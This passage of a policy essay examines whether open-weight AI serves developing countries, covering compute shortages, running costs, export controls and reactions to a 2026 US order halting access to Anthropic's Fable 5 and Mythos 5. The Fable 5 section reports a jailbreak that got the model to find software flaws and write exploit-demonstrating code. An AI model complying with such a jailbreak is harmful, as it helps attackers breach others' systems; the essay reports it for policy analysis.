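The models responsible for this attack were closed and held by their developer, so keeping weights private would not have prevented it. The incident is also good evidence that defenders benefit from a capable model that nobody else can block. But the model used, GLM-5.2, was well behind the frontier at the time, so the incident doesn't show that defenders need the newest weights. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised others to have their own model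 ready before an attack.

Better vetting could solve part of the problem if the companies hosting models recognised accredited investigators. Vetting would not help an organisation that can't send its data to a foreign company, or whose government that company refuses to serve. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* makes a related argument for activists under authoritarian governments, who are unlikely to appear on any official list of trusted users.

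It is unsettled whether openness helps defence more than attack overall. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence built against one attack can block millions of others. Papadatos thinks this is exaggerated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Both can be right about different organisations. A large technology company can act within days on what it learns from one attack, while a hospital with two technicians may take a year.

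### The industry letter

The technology industry put its case to Washington in a letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and OpenAI and Google soon joined. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Amazon also signed later, but Anthropic did not.

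The signatories argue that open weights let small organisations use advanced AI cheaply, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. On safety, they say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find flaws in an open model, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions".

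Amodei accepts the points about access, competition and control. He rejects the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The letter offers little evidence on this beyond the history of open-source software, where publishing a flaw usually leads someone to fix it, but nobody can fix a flaw in human immunity that way.

Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. But their positions are closer than the publicity suggested. The signatories don't say when a restriction would stop being premature, and the letter doesn't rule out testing the most capable models before release or withholding any that fail.

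The letter is also about American interests. It mentions sovereignty and access, two of the main concerns of the G77 and the African Union, but in relation to American factories, hospitals and classrooms. Developing countries could use most of its arguments, though the signatories didn't make them on those countries' behalf.

### Who bears the harm

The people most exposed to misuse of a model may have the least say in whether its developer releases it. In 2022 criminals used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to disrupt Costa Rica's tax and customs systems so badly that the president declared a national emergency. Another attack weeks later forced the public health service to shut down its computers. The attackers did this without a frontier model, but such models could let many more people cause similar harm.

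AISI tested how well models could attack a simulated network that had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results probably overstate how well a model would do against a large bank. They may be a fair guide to an attack on a small ministry or provincial hospital that has no security team. Cheap models also give criminals a reason to attack poorer victims, because a criminal who spends a few dollars on each attempt can profit from small ransoms.

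Health defences are uneven too. At the end of 2021, a year after Britain and the United States began vaccinating people against Covid-19, fewer than one in ten Africans was fully vaccinated. An engineered pathogen would spread across borders wherever someone made it, and countries that got vaccines last would probably lose more lives.

Governments in developing countries therefore have their own reasons to want some weights withheld, although the G77 hasn't raised those reasons in its statements on the new UN bodies. But these countries would gain much less from a delay than richer ones if only large Western companies could use the time. A bank in London with early access to a closed model can spend six months repairing its systems. A hospital in Malawi would benefit mainly when the makers of its software fixed the flaws for everyone, and only if someone there installed the updates.

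## Whether open weights give developing countries the access they seek

A developing country loses a lot when a developer withholds a good model, if such a model is the main thing it lacks. If it mainly lacks chips, electricity and engineers, it loses less because it couldn't have made full use of the model, and the G77's requests for compute and training matter more than the dispute over release. Which shortage matters more depends on the user. A team in Kampala that adapts a small model to Ugandan languages needs far less hardware than a government that wants a frontier model for its whole civil service.

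### Where the compute is

In Epoch AI's public dataset of known AI chip clusters, the United States had about three quarters of the combined performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) gives almost the same split for the 500 largest known clusters, with 10% for the rest of the world. The panel probably used the same data, so its figures aren't independent confirmation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which also reports these shares, warns that low coverage may have distorted the trend in China's share.

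In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) estimate that in 2024 the United States had 67% of the power capacity of data centres equipped for AI. Based on published building plans, they expect its share to reach 73% by 2030, with China at about 5% and the ten largest national markets at 93% combined. Their method relies on public evidence about each site, so the low Chinese figure may partly reflect how little Chinese operators disclose.

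The usual figures for Africa cover all data centres, including ones that store email and run banks' systems, so they don't measure AI compute. *Africa’s data centre capacity on back foot, despite investment push* (Mzekandaba, 2026) gives the most common figure, 0.6% of world capacity, which comes from the Africa Data Centres Association, a trade body. The association counts 360 megawatts in operation. It expects Africa's share to stay level even if companies build everything they have announced, because other regions are building too. Mzekandaba also quotes a world total of 5.5 gigawatts, which would put Africa's share above 6%, so that total is either wrong or covers only part of the industry.

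An official at the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's investment arm, put Africa's capacity at about 500 megawatts, or 1% of the world's, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power*. The newspaper's own world total of 122 gigawatts would make it about 0.4%. Africa's share is tiny on any of these estimates.

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that the continent has roughly 15,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. A single Oracle cluster planned in the United States would have 131,072, according to Epoch AI's dataset, though Oracle may never build it.

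Few African countries have AI chips that the public can rent. Oxford researchers checked 225 cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries. South Africa was the only African country among the 33, and Brazil the only South American one, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The method shows which types of chip a region offers but not how many, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes an earlier version of it. The largest systems are rarer still. In November 2026 Google did not offer its own AI chips anywhere in Africa, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026).

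These maps understate what Africans can use, because a developer in Accra can rent a chip in Belgium. They also overstate how much compute other countries control. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a review of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. A country can therefore host a data centre and still depend on an operator that has to obey American law.

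### Power, payment and skills

Electricity limits how much compute Africa can add. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) puts Ethiopia's entire generating capacity at roughly 9,500 megawatts. By Epoch AI's figures, one AI campus planned in Texas would need 2,200 megawatts, nearly a quarter of that. Only about a quarter of Nigeria's installed capacity works. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) reports the suspension of a flagship Kenyan data-centre project and describes it as a sign that plans exceed what the grid can supply.

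These shortages mostly rule out training frontier models and building very large data centres. Open weights help because someone else has already paid for the training, and running a finished model takes far less power than training one.

Cloud services are also harder to pay for and slower to reach from Africa. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Take the Train* that cloud companies want payment by international bank card, but in 2021 only about 4% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card. Many use mobile money, which the big cloud companies barely support. Prices are in dollars, so customers in Nigeria or Ghana pay more when the naira or cedi falls. A signal from Africa takes 74 to 84 milliseconds to reach a distant server and return, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. Nobody would notice that delay in a typed answer, but it could add to awkward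 pauses in a spoken conversation.

People who rent chips or use a hosted model face all these obstacles, while those who download a small model and run it on a laptop avoid most of them. This practical advantage of open weights has little to do with how capable the model is.

No form of access makes up for missing staff and institutions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an Indian programme that used AI to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The programme saved many from blindness because a care network already existed to treat the patients identified by the screening. According to Reuters' *AI could lift Sub-Saharan Africa economy 4% if power, internet improve* (2026), an International Monetary Fund paper estimated that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years if power, internet access and digital skills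 improve, and perhaps almost nothing if they don't.

The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) argues that high public debt leaves developing countries' governments little room for costly AI industrial policies, but that they can still help businesses adopt existing AI.

### What developers choose, and why

African developers who build their own tools often start from Chinese open-weight models. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, attributes this to cost, access and control rather than loyalty to China. She cites Sunflower, a language model for Uganda that its developer built on Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developer used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train further but need less compute to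 run. They can fit on a phone and handle speech, which helps people who can't read well.

Sunflower is good evidence that open weights meet a need, because a Ugandan team could change the model and switch to a different company's model when that suited it better. But the team moved towards smaller models that need less hardware, so its work is not evidence of demand for frontier weights.

Munga also cites counts from Hugging Face, where developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen and 83,000 derived from Google's models. These counts show that Qwen is popular with people who modify models, but not how many of those people live in developing countries or whether anyone uses the modified models. One hobbyist can publish dozens of variants in a week, while a hospital that runs a model unchanged adds nothing to the count.

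Most people in developing countries who use AI probably don't download models. In mid-2025 more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Middle-income countries have about three quarters of the world's people, so they still use ChatGPT much less per person than rich countries do. But a very large number of people there have found access through a company's servers good enough for what they want.

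The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) also found that many developing countries are adopting what it calls "Small AI". Together, this evidence suggests that the public makes heavy use of hosted chatbots and that local developers make heavy use of small and medium open-weight models. There is much less evidence that anyone in Africa runs the largest open models, though governments and banks that do might not announce it.

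### What it costs to run a very large model

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, often two. Compressing a model from two bytes to half a byte per parameter reduces the memory by three quarters, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5,600 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 1,400 when compressed to half a byte each. Nvidia's B200, a chip that many data centres use, has about 180 gigabytes of usable memory, so a standard server with eight of them could just hold the compressed model. That would leave only about 40 gigabytes for processing users' requests. A ministry that wanted a usable service would therefore need a second server, bringing the total to 16 chips. With Nvidia's newer B300, which has 288 gigabytes, eight chips would be enough.

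Epoch AI estimates in its dataset that Oracle's planned cluster of B200 chips will need $6.6 billion of hardware and 262 megawatts of power. That is roughly $50,000 and 2 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the other equipment. These are 2025 estimates for a huge order, and a ministry buying two servers would probably pay more per chip.

At that price, 16 chips cost about $800,000, or $200,000 a year if they last four years. They draw 32 kilowatts, or about 280,000 kilowatt-hours a year if they run continuously. At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $42,000. The total is about $240,000 a year, before paying for engineers, a building or a spare server. If the ministry had to run the machines on diesel generators at 40 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $112,000.

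A small model is much cheaper to run. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 takes up 7 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it fits on a good desktop computer. A $2,500 machine that lasts four years and draws half a kilowatt around the clock would cost about $1,300 a year, including electricity.

Suppose the ministry pays for access, and its 5,000 employees each make ten requests a day for 250 working days a year. Companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. If a request and its answer together average 2,000 tokens, the ministry uses 25 billion tokens a year. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, it pays $75,000 a year.

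| Way of using AI | Memory for the weights | Equipment | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on the ministry's own servers | 1,400 GB | 16 B200 chips | $240,000, plus staff, building and spares |
| A 14-billion-parameter model on one computer | 7 GB | One desktop with a good graphics card | $1,300, plus some staff time |
| A hosted model for 5,000 employees | None | Ordinary computers and an internet connection | $75,000 at $3 per million tokens; $250,000 at $10 |

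The desktop couldn't serve 5,000 people, so its cost isn't directly comparable with the other two. The price per token is also an assumption. Companies charge very different amounts for different models. At $10 per million tokens, the hosted model would cost about as much as the ministry's own servers.

A hosted model is often cheaper because the hosting company shares its chips among customers in many time zones, while a ministry's servers sit idle at night. At $3 per million tokens, the ministry would need to use about 80 billion tokens a year, an average of about 2,500 a second, to justify spending $240,000 on running its own copy. A local cloud company that ran one copy for several ministries and universities could get closer to that volume.

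The example also weakens a common argument for restriction, that poor countries couldn't run frontier models anyway. Most governments could afford $240,000 a year, and a hospital's generator could supply 32 kilowatts. But if a service for millions of citizens needed a hundred times as many chips, it would cost $24 million a year, and its 1,600 chips would be more than a tenth of Africa's estimated stock.

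### Dependence on the chips, the cloud and the next release

In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2026) argues that free weights can leave a country dependent on the chips, software and engineers needed to use them. These cost far more than the weights, so a company or state can give the model away and earn money or influence from the rest. Alibaba's free Qwen models, for instance, bring customers to its cloud business. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with it, which could affect the kind of shared regional service that would make the model affordable.

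She compares this with how China sold telephone networks. In 2006 the Chinese equipment maker ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network. Unlike Western lenders, ZTE did not ask Ethiopia to open up its economy. Ethiopia accepted, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia awarded the contracts without competition, took on debts it would repay over more than a decade, and lost much of its bargaining power. It divided the next contract between ZTE and another Chinese company, Huawei, to regain some of that power.

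Ethiopia's experience supports both sides. The country did become dependent, but it also got a phone network that no Western lender would finance on those terms. A government that turned down such an offer to protect its independence might have left millions of people without phones for years.

Her second case is closer to AI. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran models from China's DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma uses the case to show how much the system relied on Chinese technology, though she notes that it also revealed Washington's power over Malaysia. The chips were more exposed to this pressure than the weights, because Malaysia would have to keep buying and servicing them and also wants American chips.

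Sharma accepts that a downloaded file is different from a telephone switch, because the developer cannot take it back. She also calls the present dependence "shallow", because a ministry can move to an American model within months. Southeast Asian developers already mix American and Chinese models on purpose. The Ugandan team's use of Gemma after Qwen fits her description of shallow dependence better than it fits her warning.

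Sharma worries about the next release, which only the developer can supply. She thinks switching could become harder as engineers, tools and adapted models accumulate around one model family. Her evidence for this is mostly about what Chinese companies are trying to do. In 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format designed for future Chinese chips, and by the spring of 2026 eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt and promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. But Sharma says making a Chinese model run on American chips still takes only days.

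China also doesn't have many chips to sell. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. Sharma notes that African projects described as sovereign rely heavily on American clouds and grants. So for now, an African ministry that adopts Qwen is more likely to run it on American chips than to have an entirely Chinese system. It would then depend on China for the model and on the United States for the chips.

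Ethiopia regained some bargaining power by finding a second supplier. Users of open weights have several suppliers from the start, as long as companies in more than one country keep publishing them. If only the United States or only China restricted its open models, developing countries would have fewer alternatives, and the dependence Sharma describes would probably deepen. Her argument is therefore a reason to worry about one-sided restrictions as well as free Chinese models. She proposes that the United States offer better open models, along with compute and financing on terms governments can accept.

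### What a narrow restriction would take away

If developers withheld only the weights of the most capable models, translation, speech recognition, advice to farmers and help with clinic records could continue much as before, because models that run on a phone or a single computer can already do such work. Better chips and more recordings of spoken Luganda would help a Ugandan team more than Kimi K3's successor would.

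Small models could still be harmed indirectly. The UN panel notes that access to frontier models is increasingly important for producing the next generation of models, partly because developers use large models to help train small ones. A company can keep its large model private and publish only the small model it helped train, so small open models could keep improving. But developing countries would depend on companies with frontier models and have less say over which languages and tasks those companies chose.

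General office work, tutoring and programming would also continue, with some loss of quality. A university could keep its older open model for routine work and pay for a hosted one when it needed something better. Open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by several months, and the restriction would widen that gap.

Frontier open weights matter most to users who need a very capable model and can't rely on someone else's servers, such as investigators who can't send evidence abroad. Universities and safety institutes that want to examine how a frontier model works need the weights themselves. Countries that the leading companies refuse to serve also need them. The US order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026 gave other governments reason to think they could be cut off next.

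If open weights were withheld, some countries would lose bargaining power even if they never ran a frontier model. A ministry negotiating with an American AI company can get a better price if it could plausibly download a rival model or have a local firm host one. The UN panel suggests cheaper hosted access and free computing time for local developers. These would offset some of the higher price, but the supplier could still cut off access.

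How much a restriction harms developing countries depends heavily on its threshold. A rule that covered only a few models above Kimi K3's level would mainly affect governments, researchers and large firms. One that also covered models the size of Qwen 3 or Gemma would stop African developers from getting new versions of the models they already build on.

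## How AI controls since 2025 have been received

Opponents of release restrictions predict that developing countries will see them as technology denial, even when the motive is safety. The best evidence so far is how governments have reacted to American measures since January 2025. The United States has limited chip exports by country, barred foreigners from two hosted models, approved a powerful hacking model for American organisations before foreign ones, and threatened Chinese companies that publish open models. These reactions are only indirect evidence, because none of the measures withheld a dangerous model's weights from all countries equally.

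### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on where advanced AI chips and closed models could go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, wrote in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that one aim was to reduce the risks of "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and largest chip clusters.

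The rule divided countries into three groups, usually called tiers. The table follows the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

| Tier | Countries | Advanced AI chips | Weights of the most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Effectively no limit | No licence needed for most users |
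| Middle | All other countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Poland | Licence needed above a small yearly amount, with caps | Licence needed, and officials would normally refuse it |
| Bottom | China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Tight restrictions, as before | Licence needed, and officials would normally refuse it |

No G77 member was in the top tier. A buyer in the middle tier could import about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. Beyond that, each country had a cap of about 50,000 chips. American cloud companies with special approval could put at most a quarter of their AI computing power in countries outside the top tier, and less than 7% in any one of those countries.

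*Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, explains that the country cap was not a hard limit, because a company that met American security standards could apply for its own allowance outside the cap. One approved Indian company could have had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2025, as many as the largest publicly known AI cluster at the time, and 320,000 by 2027.

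Most developing countries would not have come near these limits. The cap for a single country was more than three times the estimated number of AI chips in all of Africa. A ministry could have bought roughly 750 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips a year without a licence, and about 16 are enough to run Kimi K3. India was closer to its cap. Its government's AI programme alone had more than 38,000 chips by June 2026, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, though some may be weaker chips that would have counted for less towards the cap.

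The rule was also the first American export control on model weights. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold almost no model had reached by then. It covered only transfers of the weights, so a bank in São Paulo could still have used such a model through the developer's servers.

The diffusion rule required no licence for published weights, because BIS judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since there is little reason to steal a model when a better one is freely available. Each improvement in open models would therefore have loosened the control on closed ones. Developers in Kampala or Bengaluru would have kept access to every open model, so reactions to the rule are evidence about chip limits and rankings of countries, not about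 withholding open weights.

### Resentment in the middle tier

Some of the strongest complaints came from Poland, a close American ally. Small Wars Journal (2025) quoted President Andrzej Duda as saying that his country had "ended up in the second basket" of states that Washington trusts less. The Polish embassy asked the US government to explain the ranking, according to the Polish Press Agency's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. The European Commission also expressed concern, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

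Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Poland was using less than a tenth of its new limit and that a deputy minister expected a problem only in the longer term. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) also thought the short-term consequences would be minor. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, it called the criteria for the top tier unclear and questioned the omission of Israel, Switzerland and many EU countries.

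Poland's complaint was therefore mainly about status. Its leaders resented being placed below allies such as Germany without explanation, even though the control would have done the country almost no harm for years. Governments in Africa or Latin America could resent a ranking for the same reason. Such resentment does not prove that a control has deprived anyone of technology.

India's government said less in public, and official sources said only that it was evaluating the rule's impact, according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India’s AI Vision* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recorded a franker discussion at a technology summit that its Indian branch held with the foreign ministry. It found that the predominant view in India was that the rule would hold back American companies' data centres there and make it harder to develop models.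 An executive from an American chip company expected India to exceed 50,000 chips soon. The participants weren't stating government policy.

The accusation about motive had some support too. PISM found "protectionist themes" in the American reasoning, such as strengthening US economic power and ensuring that foreign AI developers relied on American technology. A government can have these aims and also sincerely fear that China will use AI to design weapons, but once it gives commercial reasons for a security rule, it can't expect other countries to believe that security was the only reason.

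The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying with most of it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted the complaint about status, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". But the administration did not promise to treat all countries alike. It offered American technology to "trusted foreign countries" and said it wanted to maintain "global AI dominance". On the same day, it warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips.

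Because the rule was withdrawn early, there are few refused licences or cancelled data centres to study, and so little evidence of how much harm the limits would have done. The rule still provides good evidence of how governments respond when another state ranks them.

American officials still worry that chips sold to other countries will end up in China. In November 2026, new American curbs affected Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, all members of the G77. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, said the four were affected because they had served as routes for passing chips on, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). Even if he is right, a company in Jakarta with no Chinese customers could wait longer for chips because of what other companies in the region did.

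### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few organisations for defensive work.

Three days later the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. An American official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. It went much further than the diffusion rule's control on weights, because it stopped people from using the models at all.

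The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The cause was a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used it to get Fable 5 to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials believed this gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

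A senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by not taking the problem seriously. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything, and said officials had first asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes without explaining why. According to the news agency ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump, said the order was meant to make Anthropic fix the flaw. He wanted the company to cooperate so that the government could lift the controls quickly. Some reports said officials feared a group linked to China would exploit the jailbreak, but these relied on anonymous sources.

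Anthropic shut the models off for everyone, including Americans. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic also objected to the order. It said that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could write the same code. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop almost all new releases from every developer. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

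Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. But if its findings were right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could get the same help from a Chinese model, and it took a better model away from ordinary users around the world.

Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

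The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The quick withdrawal is good evidence that safety was a real motive. Officials objected to a particular defect and lifted the controls after the company fixed it, which they had little reason to do if they wanted to keep foreigners behind. But restricting access by nationality did not fit the danger well, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Officials probably used export control law, which works by nationality, because it was the quickest tool available. Critics can also quote the commerce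 secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said the review would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", as reported in India Gazette's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

### Official reactions and commentary

The order also applied to citizens of allied countries, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) points out. It treated a British bank and a Brazilian one alike, so it did not single out developing countries. But it showed all of them that the US government could cut off their access in an afternoon.

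Officials in India, Anthropic's second-largest market, responded by asking for guarantees. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the technology ministry, raised the matter in Washington in late June. He said India needed to know whether American AI would be a reliable source of technology, because "we can't have abrupt cut-offs" (ANI, *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks*, 2026). By his account, the Americans replied that access would not be a problem for "trusted partners". *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) also reports that India received a pledge of continued access.

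In these remarks, Krishnan asked what the United States' concerns were and how it would handle such cases in future, but didn't accuse it of technology denial. Other Indian government sources told ANI that Washington wanted some restrictions in place before AI spread widely. They acknowledged that AI could have far-reaching effects on cybersecurity and said India was supporting its own models to gain strategic autonomy.

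The government also asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend ways to become more self-reliant, according to Kumar. His article relies on a report in The Economic Times, which cited an unnamed source. According to the same report, India wanted more domestic data centres to keep processing in the country.

Politicians and commentators were less restrained. Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from India's ruling party, complained that the United States had cut off every foreigner "overnight, without notice". He said India had no alternative to building its own AI, according to Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026). He was speaking for himself, not the government. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a $5 billion fund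 and calls to adopt open-source models.

Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, made a similar argument about Africa. He writes about technology in development work and does not represent any African government. He called access that a foreign regulator can revoke "a subscription with a kill switch" and recommended small open models that run on health workers' phones. He thought it unrealistic for African countries to train frontier models this decade. The African Union's Peace and Security Council had already demanded African sovereignty over AI in April, so the order did not prompt that demand.

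Neither Surya's argument nor Vota's depended on Washington having a hidden motive. Vota wrote that his point held whatever one thought of the security rationale. A government may believe the stated reason for a restriction and still conclude that it needs models nobody can switch off. Better explanations from Washington would help with accusations of bad faith, but they wouldn't remove this reason for wanting open weights.

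India's mild official response is weak evidence of how Kenya or Bolivia would respond to another order. American officials had good reasons to reassure India, which has a large market and belongs to Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain arrangement. They might not meet with a smaller country, which would also have less to lose by complaining at the UN.

### Who gets the strongest hacking models

American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. On 26 June the US government approved access for a group of American organisations, four days before it lifted the export controls.

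On 30 June Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to other members, including international ones. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored. It named Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American, as Glasswing partners, but did not name the international members or their countries. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but this is different from using Mythos 5 to protect British systems.

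India asked for reliable access to Anthropic's models, and its talks with Washington touched on power grids and other critical infrastructure. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs, told ANI that the United States would continue a "gradual measured approach" to releasing the models, one that was safe for both countries and "all our trusted partners". He gave no details because the talks were too sensitive to discuss in public.

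Organisations outside the United States therefore had to satisfy both the company and the US government. There are good reasons to vet them, since a model that can repair a power grid's software can also help someone attack it, and officials can check an American utility more easily than a foreign one. But nobody has published the criteria, so governments can't prepare to meet them. If managers at the electricity company in Accra don't know what would make it trusted, they may reasonably suspect that the decision depends on Ghana's relations with Washington. The diffusion rule caused similar suspicion in Warsaw.

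Organisations that are left out still benefit when others find and fix flaws in software they all use. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both let leading security firms and researchers search major open-source projects for flaws. In July the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, disclosed 442 flaws in three days, probably found with AI tools. A hospital in Lusaka can also get those fixes for free, but its staff or someone else there must install them.

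### Threats against Chinese developers

In late July 2026 American officials threatened the makers of the open models that many developing countries use. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of American models, which means training its own models on their outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations that American exporters can't supply without a licence.

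The officials complained about the theft of American technology, not the danger of publishing a capable model. Uren suspects that money matters even more than this suggests, because free models as good as Kimi K3 undermine the business of American AI companies. He cites an Axios report that every few months the leading companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models. He also quotes two specialists, one of them at OpenAI, who doubt that distillation explains how good Kimi K3 is.

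This is therefore a poor test of how developing countries would receive a safety rule, though it does show how safety and commercial motives get mixed up. A model that is easy to misuse may also be a strong commercial rival, and officials who act against it for one reason will find it hard to prove that the other played no part. If Washington later withheld a dangerous American model on safety grounds, foreign governments would remember that it had threatened Moonshot for commercial reasons.

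These were still threats when Uren wrote on 24 July, though he thought it almost certain that some Chinese companies would be added to the list. The threats didn't stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's weights.

A listing would make it harder for a Chinese developer to buy American chips, which could slow its next model, but it wouldn't by itself prevent a university in Nairobi from downloading the developer's models. Financial sanctions could affect users more directly. American websites might stop hosting a sanctioned company's models, and foreign banks and cloud companies might avoid the company to protect their business in the United States.

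Chinese commentators have seen American controls in general as an attempt to deny other countries technology. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises an analysis by a Chinese research institute, which argues that the United States uses export controls to consolidate its technological dominance. The institute contrasts this with Chinese open models, which it says come without geopolitical conditions. This may change, since Beijing is considering its own export limits. Despite its criticism of American controls, the institute thinks the two countries could jointly govern models that help people make biological weapons.

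### G77 and BRICS wording before and after June 2026

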